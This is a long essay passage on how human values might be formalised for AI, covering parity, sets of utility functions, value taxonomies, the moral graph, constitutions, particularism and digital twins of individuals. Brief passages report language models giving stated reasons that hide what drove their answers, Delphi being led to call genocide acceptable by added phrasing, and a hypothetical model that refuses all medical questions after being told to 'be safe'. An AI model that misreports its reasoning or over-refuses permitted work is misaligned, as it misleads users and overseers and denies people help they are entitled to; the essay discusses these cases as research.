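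Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that options can be comparable in a fourth way, by being "on a par". In *Human in the Loop!*, she describes such options as qualitatively different but "in the same neighbourhood of value overall". Her argument for this fourth relation starts with a post abroad that pays so badly that staying is clearly better, which makes the two options comparable. The pay then rises in small steps until it reaches the real offer. If one small rise can never make comparable options incomparable, Mara's real options must be comparable too, and since none of the three usual relations holds between them, there must be a fourth. The weak point is that similar arguments from small steps seem to prove false conclusions, such as that nobody is bald.

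Parity requires a bigger change to utility theory than some related ideas, such as Derek Parfit's notion of imprecise comparability. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang attributes two claims to the standard view: that we can always measure the difference between ranked items in units of value, and that every comparison comes out as better, worse or equal. Imprecise comparability requires giving up only the first claim, whereas parity requires giving up both.

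Chang offers a test to separate parity from its rivals. She thinks nothing about the options themselves forbids flipping a coin if they are incomparable in her narrower sense, or if vagueness or uncertainty leaves the choice open. But if they are on a par, she thinks the options themselves never justify flipping a coin. The test is not very convincing for small decisions. Wang gives the example of a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, where neither city is better and they are not equally good, and it seems fine to pick one arbitrarily. Chang could answer that this is fine because we want to save time, which has nothing to do with how the cities compare. But then a program could not infer much about which relation holds from people's willingness to flip a coin.

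Chang thinks people resolve such choices by committing to an option. If Mara commits to caring for her father, her commitment gives her a new reason to stay. She can also drift into staying without committing to it. In a 2025 talk, Chang argued that a machine may predict how someone would commit but cannot commit for her (Cheng, *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*). A formulation written before Mara decides should therefore leave the options unranked, even if the program can guess what she will do. In a 2026 interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, *Ruth Chang*, Chang compares a machine that forces a ranking to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career. The career may be perfectly good, but the child has not made a life of her own by committing to it.

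Chang proposes that AI systems should detect hard choices and hand them to people. According to *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, a one-year project under her direction set out to build simplified models of this kind. In recruitment, the system would rank candidates where it could and flag those on a par. The hiring committee would then decide what mattered most, and its answer would change how the system ranked later candidates. Her team has also been working on a prototype app that would use a language model to help people with personal choices, by listing the values at stake and asking for a commitment. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) earlier drew on Chang's work to describe dilemmas in designing, training and deploying AI systems, but treated them as problems of vagueness.

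Wang agrees that machines miss hard choices but thinks Chang's earlier writing on AI did not engage with particular technologies or explain what goes wrong when a machine misses one. Mara's case suggests one thing that could go wrong. If a program reported that "staying is better by four points," she would have a reason to stop thinking, and the four points would come from weights she may not have.

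### Using several utility functions at once

Mathematicians can accept the small-improvement argument and still represent values with numbers. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 how much of utility theory still holds without completeness. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that, under technical conditions, preferences that meet the theory's other requirements can be represented by a set of utility functions. The person considers one gamble at least as good as another only when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

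Suppose Mara's set contains the two weightings from before.

| | Total with care at 0.40 | Total with care at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Old offer | 59 | 65.5 |
| New offer | 59.6 | 66.2 |
| Staying | 63 | 58.5 |

The new offer scores higher than the old one under both weightings, so the program ranks it higher. Whether either offer scores higher than staying depends on the weighting, so the program leaves those comparisons open. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. Including all the weightings between these two would not change the result, because an option that scores higher than another under both also scores higher under every weighting between them.

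The set also shows that more money would not settle the choice, but better care for her father might. Even a perfect income score of 100 raises the offer only to 62 on the weighting that gives the most to care. If the hospital could house him nearby and the original offer's care score rose from 20 to 35, going abroad would win by 65 to 63 on that weighting and by 70 to 58.5 on the other.

Someone still has to decide which weightings belong in the set. If the set contains every possible weighting, the program can rank one option above another only when the first is at least as good on every criterion, so it cannot rank the Holocaust against the cake. If the set is very small, the weights are again falsely precise. A set that includes a weight of 0.40 for care but excludes 0.41 also has a sharp boundary, which is hard to defend if Mara's values are blurred.

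The set also doesn't explain why the options are unranked. Broome could treat each weighting as one way of making "better" precise. Wlodek Rabinowicz has used a similar structure to model parity, counting two options as on a par when it is permissible to prefer either. Someone who thinks that Mara has exact weights without knowing them could use the same set to list what those weights might be. That person might then give each weighting a probability and average the scores. With equal probabilities, the old offer averages 62.25 and staying averages 60.75, so averaging ranks two options that the set left unranked.

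The set also doesn't determine what Mara should do. If the program lets her choose freely whenever her options are unranked, she could turn down the new offer to stay where she is, and later leave home for the old offer. Neither choice goes against her preferences, but she ends up with the same job at lower pay than the new offer. The program can prevent this by recording what she has turned down and warning her before she accepts anything worse.

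An analysis can still be useful when it leaves the choice open. Wang describes a project in which researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers in the United States. They recorded the number of deaths, the differences in access between regions and the distance organs travelled under each rule. They could discard rules that did worse than another on every measure, and they left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

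### Building uncertainty into objectives

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Impossibility theorems show that no ranking can satisfy several attractive principles at once. Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting is the best known, but Eckersley relies mainly on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations. One of them runs roughly as follows, starting from a population of very happy people:

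1. Make them slightly happier and add a great many people whose lives are barely worth living. This does not make things worse.
2. Give everyone the same low level of welfare, slightly above that of the people just added. If there are enough of them, the gain in equality makes this at least as good.
3. Make everyone slightly better off. This is an improvement.
4. The result is a huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living. But some population of very happy people, which we can take as our starting point, is at least as good as any population like that.

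Together, the first three judgements imply that the final population is better than the original, which contradicts the fourth. A complete and transitive ranking must therefore violate at least one of the four.

Eckersley proposes leaving some of the comparisons open. At least two must stay open, because any three judgements settle the fourth by transitivity. For example, the first three together imply that the final population is better than the original.

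Alternatively, the program can give each judgement a probability of being correct. Every complete ranking contradicts at least one of the four judgements, so their probabilities of being wrong add up to at least 100%, and at least one judgement must have a 25% or greater probability of being wrong. The program therefore cannot become nearly certain of all four, however much evidence it collects. In a cycle of n + 1 judgements, at least one must have a probability of being wrong of 1/(n + 1) or more.

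A critic can answer that one of the judgements is false. Some philosophers accept that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a view into a powerful system while people disagree about it so much. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the correct ranking has gaps. Eckersley also argues that learning from human feedback would not avoid the problem, since supervisors who compare populations two at a time will make the same conflicting judgements.

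When the objective does not determine what to do, the system could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or treat the open options as equal. Eckersley considers none of these ideal. With probabilities, the system can follow a more flexible rule. It takes the action most likely to be best if that action leads by a set margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. This rule would suit Mara, who has time to think and wants to decide for herself, but it suits a self-driving car much less well because the car has to choose a path at every moment. Wang points out that engineers now settle the car's choices in advance by tuning weights that nobody defends as an ethical judgement.

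## Values as lists, graphs and texts

Mara's weight of 0.40 on her father's care records how much it matters to her relative to income and career, but not what she means by care, when it matters most, or why she thinks she owes it to him. Researchers have tried to keep this information with other formats, including ready-made lists, graphs and ordinary prose.

### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz holds that people in very different cultures recognise the same ten broad values. He arranges them in a circle in this order: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (which share a segment), benevolence and universalism. Neighbouring values have similar motives, so people can usually pursue them together, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Benevolence (concern for the people one is close to) is roughly opposite achievement (personal success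 by the standards of one's society). Respondents rate items such as equality or pleasure as guiding principles in their lives. Osman and d'Inverno describe the scale as running from −1, for something the respondent opposes, to 7, for something of supreme importance.

A program that used the circle would not need to invent categories, and it could compare Mara with many thousands of other people. The circle also gives a reason to expect a conflict between her career and her father. Bardi and colleagues found that opposed values tend to shift in opposite directions, which gives the arrangement some support.

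But the categories divide what Mara cares about in a way she might not recognise. In Schwartz's original questionnaire, loyalty counts toward benevolence, honouring one's parents toward conformity, and the safety of one's family toward security. If "family comes first" covers all three for her, the program would split one concern across three values and average it with her ratings of politeness and national security.

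In *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, Osman and d'Inverno give other reasons for not adopting a fixed list. They found that the values of firefighters in Costa Rica were "categorically different" from those of firefighters in Catalonia, and they cite evidence that new technologies keep giving rise to new values. Both groups of firefighters may well share Schwartz's ten values and differ in how they apply them. But a program advising firefighters would then need a description of how they apply those values, which the list leaves out.

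### From a general value to something a computer can check

Osman and d'Inverno define only a structure for values, called a value taxonomy, and let people fill it with their own. The taxonomy runs from general labels such as fairness, through more specific labels, down to properties, which are conditions that a computer can check. A label can have more than one parent, so "equal treatment" can come under both equality and social justice.

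Their main example is uHelp, an app through which people ask acquaintances for help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they did not want members who only asked for help. A program could check this by comparing how often each member asks for help and how often she gives it. But it would wrongly treat a member as greedy if she volunteered repeatedly and nobody chose her. Counting offers of help would correct this. A second community, which supported older people, rejected balanced give and take because its older members mostly needed help and couldn't offer much. For them, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

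The model keeps all of these meanings in one general taxonomy and gives them different importance in different contexts, from −1 for opposition to 1 for the greatest importance. A meaning with zero importance has no effect in that context. As people's understanding of a value changes, they can add meanings or revise the importance of existing ones. Each taxonomy belongs to a person or group, and the notation can also express what one person or group believes another values. A group's taxonomy describes the group as a whole, though some members may disagree with it. Osman and d'Inverno leave open how the group should agree on one.

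To measure how well someone's behaviour fits a value, they suggest this formula:

fit = Σ (importance of property × how far the behaviour satisfies it) / number of properties

In their example, a community assigns an importance of 1 to balanced give and take and satisfies it to degree 0.5. It assigns an importance of 0.5 to the even division of work and satisfies it to degree 0.9. Its fit with fairness is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475. This number is hard to interpret by itself, because even a community that fully satisfied both would score only 0.75.

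Mara's loyalty to her father could go into the same format. Suppose she divides it into keeping him safe, with an importance of 0.9, and keeping him company, with an importance of 0.7. The program counts him as safe if someone could reach him within half an hour of a fall, and as having company if he eats with someone he knows at least four days a week.

| | Someone can reach him | He eats with someone he knows | Fit with loyalty |
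|---|---|---|---|
| Mara stays | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Mara goes and he lives alone | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Mara goes and a cousin moves in | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

With a cousin in the house, going abroad fits Mara's loyalty better than staying. She might be relieved, or she might object that loyalty means being there herself. In that case the program could check whether her father eats with Mara, and going abroad with the cousin in the house would drop to 0.45. Choosing which property to check makes Mara consider what loyalty means to her, which setting a weight on "care" would not have done.

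The rules for importance are less convincing. Osman and d'Inverno require a general value's importance to be an average of the importance of the values or properties directly below it, and their examples use a simple average. Mara's loyalty therefore has an importance of 0.8. If she adds ringing her father on his birthday, with an importance of 0.2, the importance of her loyalty falls to 0.6, although she cares about him as much as before. Their conditions also allow the program to use the highest importance instead, which avoids this problem. But a general value could still never matter more than its most important part, and Mara might care enormously about her father without thinking that any single arrangement for him matters that much.

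A property can also fail to match its label. In Osman and d'Inverno's formula for balanced give and take, requests divided by offers must be greater than 1, so a member who asks for more help than she offers counts as fair. Their description in words means the opposite. This is presumably a slip, but a computer would follow the formula. Osman and d'Inverno expect communities to agree on the labels and engineers to write the properties, so the people who hold a value may be unable to check the properties the computer uses.

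In *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, Fish and Stark (2021) argue that formal models in general use measurable stand-ins for values and represent a narrow range of values most easily. For instance, if equality requires equal social standing, a statistic about how a system distributes benefits between groups cannot capture it. Fish and Stark also argue that people who build such models take part in the dispute about what a value means, whether they intend to or not. They want the people affected to help build the model, designers to use it only in the setting it was made for, and everyone to ask first whether a formal model is appropriate.

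### The moral graph

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them*, try to keep more of people's own understanding of their values. Following Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects a value, because it concerns something they cherish about the friendship.

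A "values card" describes one value with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person pays attention to when choosing. The list distinguishes values that share a name. One person who values honesty may attend to how strong her evidence is, another to how listeners could misunderstand her, and a third to whether her words feel true to herself. A card for Mara might list moments when her father wants company but won't ask for it, and signs that he is hiding how he feels.

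OpenAI funded the study, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*. The researchers recruited 500 Americans representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. The hypothetical users were a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and someone who wanted to know what weapons the rioters of January 6, 2021, had used.

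GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. When participants replied with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asked what good it protected, when they had lived by it themselves, or what a person they admired would pay attention to. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants. The researchers then merged cards that seemed to express the same value, which left 85 values.

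To connect the cards, GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person in each had become wiser. If most of those who judged a pair of values said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second and labelled it with the context. The resulting moral graph had 100 arrows. In the parenting case, participants thought that someone who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser, because curiosity better achieved what discipline was meant to achieve. They saw no such relation between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, so the graph left those two unranked.

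About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their value was placed fairly in the graph after seeing one value that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. Klingefjord and colleagues elsewhere say the second result shows that people endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own, but someone can accept a result as fair and still think the other side is wrong. Participants' satisfaction is also weak evidence that the cards were accurate, because many participants in the choice-blindness experiment defended answers they had not given.

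One interview shows that a card can leave out something important. A participant wrote that abortion was murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. GPT-4 asked about her own life and drew up a card called "Religious Adherence", which told ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that this could mean encouraging Muslims or Buddhists in a false religion. GPT-4 answered that the card concerned only how ChatGPT would treat her, although the study was collecting values to guide a model that everyone would use. She accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians", and GPT-4 thanked her without showing her a revised version. The card recorded that faith guided her choices, but not that she thought abortion was wrong or that she had accepted the card only for Christians.

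### What the "wiser" judgement measures

Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, for example because the first clarifies what was important about the second or balances it with other concerns. This definition lets people compare values without agreeing on an ultimate moral principle. Mara might at first choose by "never leave him alone" and later by "make sure he has people around him whom he trusts", and feel that the later value explains what she had wanted from the earlier one.

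Participants judged stories that GPT-4 had written to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, rather than applying this definition directly. They could therefore have said yes because the second value was wiser, because the story was persuasive, or because they already preferred the second value. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the stories and that they do not know how much a convincing story can sway people. A better experiment would give some participants a story in which the person moves from the second value to the first. If they also said that this person had become wiser, the arrows would mostly reflect how the stories were told.

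The researchers also tested whether the values of people with relevant expertise rank highly in the graph. They used GPT-4 to find 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value these participants expressed most often, in 22% of the conversations, was "Informed Autonomy". Its rank rose as the researchers added more participants' judgements, but only when they scored values with PageRank, the algorithm Google originally used to rank web pages. Under PageRank, a value gains more from being judged wiser than a high-scoring value than from being judged wiser than a low-scoring one. When the researchers counted votes instead, Informed Autonomy fell slightly. The result is promising, but it covers only one value and one question. PageRank also scores every value, so it ranks even pairs that participants left unranked, and a developer who trains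 a model on the highest-scoring values may rely on rankings that participants never gave.

The researchers also tested whether values collected for one question applied to the others. Participants were as likely to select a value from another question (38.3%) as one from their own (38.2%). But the researchers had chosen which values to show by their similarity to the participant's own card, which made participants more likely to select values from other questions. The result could also mean that the cards are vaguer than they look, since a card that seems equally suitable for advice on abortion and on a child's homework may give little guidance on either.

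### Written constitutions and thick models

A simpler option is to write values down in ordinary language and let a language model interpret them. In constitutional AI, a model compares possible answers using a list of principles, and developers use these comparisons for training. In a 2024 talk, also called *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them*, Klingefjord criticised a principle in the constitution of Anthropic's model Claude that asked for answers supporting "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". He argued that people understand freedom differently and that the principle does not specify when it applies. A version of the method in which members of the public proposed the principles produced even vaguer ones, such as that the AI should be fun.

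*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares such texts with preferences and with "thick models of value", which specify what kind of thing a value is and how values relate to one another, but not which values anyone should have.

| Format | Example | Problems according to Edelman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Raters choosing the better of two answers | They do not distinguish values from addiction or social pressure, and they contain no reasons |
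| Unstructured text | Constitutions for AI models | Principles have no fixed relation to one another, and slogans can pass for values |
| Thick models | Values cards and the moral graph | They are still mostly theoretical, have few implementations and need several disciplines to work together |

They object that a preference ranking leaves out the reasons behind it, as Zhi-Xuan and other colleagues had already argued. They add that this makes disagreements between groups harder to resolve. If one community ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks it below, the rankings omit the arguments about truth, democracy and dignity that might help the two communities agree.

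Text can include those arguments, but Edelman and colleagues think it does not constrain how a model uses them. Suppose a model is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing would help the student learn, and explaining the ideas might do some of both. "Helpful" does not specify which response to give, so the model relies on patterns from its training and may respond differently next time. If the developer adds "but be safe" after an unrelated accident, the model might start refusing all medical questions.

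These are good objections to short lists of principles, but text doesn't have to be short or vague. Mara could write that she wants to be near her father because nobody else notices when he is hiding something, and that she would feel differently if he asked her to stop. None of the formulas above can represent all of that. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude that gives reasons for many of its instructions. Edelman and colleagues could reply that a model still has to decide how those reasons combine in a new case. But a language model also has to interpret the words on a values card, such as "signs that he is hiding how he feels". The cards mainly add a fixed place for each kind of information, which makes it easier to check what a model relied on.

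There is little evidence yet that this makes models behave better. The main working example in *Full-Stack Alignment* is the moral graph, which three of the paper's researchers built. They had not trained a model on the graph when they published their study of it, so their results are about what participants thought of it.

### Whether a required structure decides too much

Any format that specifies what a value must look like will exclude some of what people offer as values. Edelman and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to filter out slogans, addictions and passing fads. They give acquiring wealth as an example of something merely instrumental. A critic can object that the designers have then taken a side before interviewing anyone. Someone who thinks building a fortune is part of a good life would first have to persuade the interviewer that this is one of his values.

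Edelman and colleagues reply that the structure works like a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they say. They also compare it to a programming language's type system, which prevents certain errors without determining what the program does. They add that refusing to choose a structure isn't neutral either, because whoever controls the wording of an unstructured text can fill it with political slogans.

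The comparison with grammar works well for some disputes. A values card or Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy can describe Mara's wish to stay as easily as her wish to go. But a grammar that couldn't express a prohibition would limit what people could say, and the values card comes close to this. It records what someone attends to when choosing, which suits people who think of morality as sensitivity to a situation. The woman who called abortion murder was stating a rule that she believed applied to everyone, and the card turned it into a description of how believers make decisions. Osman and d'Inverno's format would have expressed her rule better, because a property can be about the act itself, for example that lying is never acceptable.

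Designers can reduce the problem by storing the person's own words next to the structured version and asking her what the structure has left out. Anyone using the woman's card would then see that she had approved it only for fellow Christians.

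## Evaluative judgement that no rule captures

The woman's condition, "only with fellow Christians", could have been written on her card. But a more radical objection to the format premise is that someone who judges well what is kind, loyal or cruel knows more than any text, formula or graph could hold. If so, a designer can't complete the format by repeatedly adding what the last version left out.

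### McDowell and the missing code

The best-known version of this objection is in John McDowell's essay "Virtue and Reason" (1979). McDowell describes a kind person as reliably sensitive to what kindness requires in each situation. He thinks that no observer could reduce her judgements to a written principle, even one she had never put into words herself. In his view, however carefully the observer drew up the code, there would be cases in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong, and not because anyone had changed their mind about kindness. Aristotle held a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, he thought that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part" and that no theory can fully deal with particular cases.

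McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to answer the objection that, without a rule, the kind person would just be reacting to one situation after another rather than applying one concept consistently. A teacher trains a pupil to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The pupil does well up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil could misunderstand the explanation too. Ultimately, the teacher relies on most people finding the same continuation natural after this training. McDowell (1984), in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, starts from the common idea that learning a word's meaning commits us, much as a contract would, to using it in certain ways. Wittgenstein's example suggests that this commitment does not come from a further rule that interprets itself. If even adding two depends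 on shared reactions, we can't dismiss judgements of kindness for depending on them too.

This removes one reason for thinking that there must be a code for kindness, but it doesn't show that there is none. Adding two also depends on shared reactions, in Wittgenstein's sense, yet a pocket calculator can do it. The case against a code for kindness must therefore depend on whether the exceptions ever run out.

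### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy argues that the same consideration can count for an act in one case and against it in another. Nate Jackson (2016) describes two of Dancy's examples in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it. Dancy also thinks that when he has to hurt his daughter to get a pin out of her heel, the pain does not count against removing it. The second example is weaker because Dancy grants that a painless method would have been better. This suggests that the pain did count against removing the pin, but that the benefit outweighed it.

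Moral particularists such as Dancy hold that whether an act is right depends on how its features combine in the situation, and that moral principles do not determine it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* says the main motivation for this view is that principles commonly have exceptions, and the exceptions often have exceptions too.

Mara's father tells her to go, which is normally a reason to go. If he says it only to hide how frightened he is, the same words may be a reason to stay. A program that gave his words a fixed weight would get one of these cases wrong. But a slightly more complicated formula can handle both:

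contribution to the case for going = strength of his stated wish × sincerity

Suppose a code multiplies the strength of a stated wish by the speaker's sincerity, scored from −1 to 1. A wish of strength 5 then adds 5 when the speaker means it and subtracts 5 when he is hiding his fear. So a code can still be possible even if the same reason counts for an act in one case and against it in another. Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz deny that reasons change sides in this way, but agree that no finite set of principles covers every case. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith are prepared to accept that reasons change sides, but they think such a set of principles exists.

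A particularist can answer that the formula needs another correction as soon as we learn something new about him. Perhaps he is frightened but wants Mara to respect his decision to hide it. If every feature can change the effect of every other, a complete table for just 30 yes-or-no features would have over a billion entries. Such a table would be a code in the mathematical sense, but nobody could write it or check it.

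Particularists still need to explain how people learn from experience. Benedict Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, says that Dancy accepts a limited role for principles, as reminders of the sort of importance a feature can have. A record of Mara's values could consist of such reminders, for instance that her father's reassurances sometimes hide fear. The record would help someone who already had good judgement, but it would not specify how a program should use the reminders.

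### What cruel acts have in common

The argument from thick concepts gives a reason to expect that the exceptions will not run out. A surgeon who withholds available anaesthetic is cruel, and so is a man who reads his sister's diary aloud at dinner, or a clerk who lets a family wait an extra week for news because he enjoys it. Apart from their cruelty, these acts seem to have nothing in common that many harmless acts lack. McDowell argued in 1981 that someone who could not even imagine sharing the concern behind such a concept would be unable to tell which new cases it covers. Philosophers call a concept "shapeless" if its cases share no distinctive property that can be described without evaluating them. If "cruel" is shapeless, engineers cannot capture it with any list of checkable properties.

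Jackson, Pettit and Smith's reply, *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), begins with how much our moral judgements depend on descriptive information. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. We then learn that she had to break it to save a life, and change our minds. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we again think she acted wrongly.

Their main argument is about learning. Each of us has met only a finite number of cruel acts, yet we can classify new acts and often agree about them. If cruel acts had nothing in common descriptively, the examples we learned from would not help us classify the next one, so we must have picked up some pattern in them.

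One answer is that cruel acts share their cruelty, which people who have the concept learn to see. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can respond that we have no separate sense for detecting cruelty. We find out what someone did, knew and intended, and two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some such way. But Tsu concludes in *Shapelessness and predication* that these philosophers have given no compelling reason to think the shapelessness claim false.

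The learning argument is persuasive evidence that there is a pattern, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if people agreed about new cases without responding to anything the cases share. But it does not show that the pattern is simple or that anyone could state it. Most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to describe it well enough for a stranger to do so. The pattern may also depend on the learner. The teacher's examples were enough for most pupils because they already found the same continuation natural, but they were not enough for the pupil who wrote 1,004.

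### A pattern that nobody can state

Suppose a neural network learned the pattern from examples, as people do. The trained network would consist of a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A computer can apply these numbers to new cases, but, like the statistical models Hibbard favours, they are not an explicit statement of anyone's values.

This matters if Mara wants to know whether the program has understood her, because she then has to be able to find its mistakes. She could object to the formula above by saying that her father's fear doesn't turn his words into a reason to stay, but she could only object to a network's answers case by case.

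Mara could ask the network for its reasons, but Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's stated reasons can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave models examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always option (A). The models tended to choose (A) on new questions too, and defended wrong answers with plausible arguments that never mentioned the order of the options. People do something similar, as the choice-blindness experiment showed. The network's explanation may still be a useful formulation if Mara agrees with it and it predicts her judgements, but then the explanation, rather than the network, is the formulation, and someone has to test it separately.

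### Delphi and Kaleido

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, was the best-known early attempt to train a model on everyday moral judgements. Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgements that Americans, mostly paid crowd workers, had made about short descriptions of behaviour. They reported that people accepted 92.1% of its answers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a general-purpose language model that they gave no examples.

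Delphi could handle some of the reversals that particularists emphasise. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as fine, and killing one to please your child as wrong. This supports Jackson, Pettit and Smith, because nobody had given it a rule about bears. But users soon found that it would call genocide acceptable if they added that it made everybody happy. Delphi had probably learned that such phrases usually make an act more acceptable, without learning when they don't. Zeerak Talat and colleagues also objected that averaging crowd workers' opinions does not produce an ethical judgement. Even setting that objection aside, the average is not any particular person's judgement.

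In *Value Kaleidoscope* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues tried to list the values that bear on a situation instead of giving a single verdict. They had GPT-4 write 218,000 values, rights and duties that might apply to 31,000 situations described by people, and called the result ValuePrism. Human reviewers judged 91% of the entries to be good. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Kaleido, to identify which values are relevant to a situation and whether each supports or opposes the act. Given a lie told to protect a friend's feelings, it would list both honesty and friendship. Reviewers preferred Kaleido's lists to GPT-4's. A list like this can help Mara notice a consideration she had missed, but it does not show which ones matter to her.

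Both systems are now mainly of historical interest, because general-purpose models can do these tasks without special training. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than advice from the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. These ratings measure approval rather than accuracy, but few people would have compared Delphi with the column at all.

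### Matching the average and matching a person

Dillion and others reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. A model could achieve this near-perfect correlation even if it had no information about any individual. Nearly everyone rates murder as worse than queue-jumping, so a model that does the same will match the average very well and will seem to match each person fairly well.

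This problem has long been a practical one in medicine, where relatives often have to decide for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. In a 2006 review of 16 studies, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that relatives and other surrogates correctly predicted what a patient would want 68% of the time. Smucker and colleagues had reported in 2000 that guessing the most common preference among elderly patients did about as well as asking the surrogate a patient had chosen. Rid and Wendler later proposed a "patient preference predictor" that would estimate what a patient would want from facts such as age and sex. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on the patient's own writings and past decisions. They argued that it was feasible but did not report a test. Given the older results, a test would have to compare the model's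 accuracy with that of both relatives' guesses and guessing the most common preference.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for about two hours each, gave a language model the transcripts, and had it predict each person's survey answers. Because people don't always repeat their own answers, the researchers divided the share of answers the model matched by the share the person repeated two weeks later. For example, if the model matches 68% of a person's answers and the person repeats 80% of them, the model scores 0.85.

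*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives the project's results. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, models with the interview scored 0.83, and 0.86 if they also had survey answers. Models that knew only demographic facts scored 0.74, so the interview helped, but demographic facts alone were enough for most of the score. In economic games, which typically test how people share money or trust strangers, the score fell to 0.66. These games are closer to moral behaviour than most survey questions.

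*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions, because the interviews are not public. The paper reports a much larger test of "digital twins", which are models of particular people. It started from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions on their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. Earlier twins built from this dataset had matched 72% of people's answers to held-out questions, or 88% after adjusting for people's own consistency.

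For the new test, 1,784 of the same people took part in one or more of 19 studies with new questions, on subjects including politics, fairness, privacy, hiring algorithms and luxury goods. The researchers gave a language model each person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text, and asked it the new questions. They registered the studies and 164 outcomes in advance, and measured accuracy like this:

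accuracy = 1 − average distance between the twin's and the person's answers / range of the scale

If Mara answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. For each question, the researchers also measured whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
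|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing, with the model's usual answers | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, but random answers reach 0.629. The twins were no more accurate, within the margin of error, than models given only demographic facts. The detailed answers improved the correlation more clearly, but at 0.197 it is still low, so the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people. People's inconsistency can't explain most of the shortfall, because even if only half the variation in their answers were stable, a perfect model of the stable part would reach a correlation of about 0.7.

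A model can score high on accuracy without capturing any of the differences between people. Suppose four people answer 3, 4, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, and a model answers 4 for all of them. Its accuracy is about 0.92, but its answers carry no information about how the four people differ. Peng and colleagues also explain why Park's team reported much higher correlations. Park's team compared each person's answers with those of her model across many questions, and a model does well on that measure just by knowing which statements most people agree with.

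Peng and colleagues report, among other distortions, that the twins differed too little from one another, relied on stereotypes and were more rational than the people they represented. A twin of Mara might therefore mostly answer as a typical nurse with an ageing father would. Its answers would often be right, but they would be least reliable where she is unusual, which is where she most needs a record of her own.

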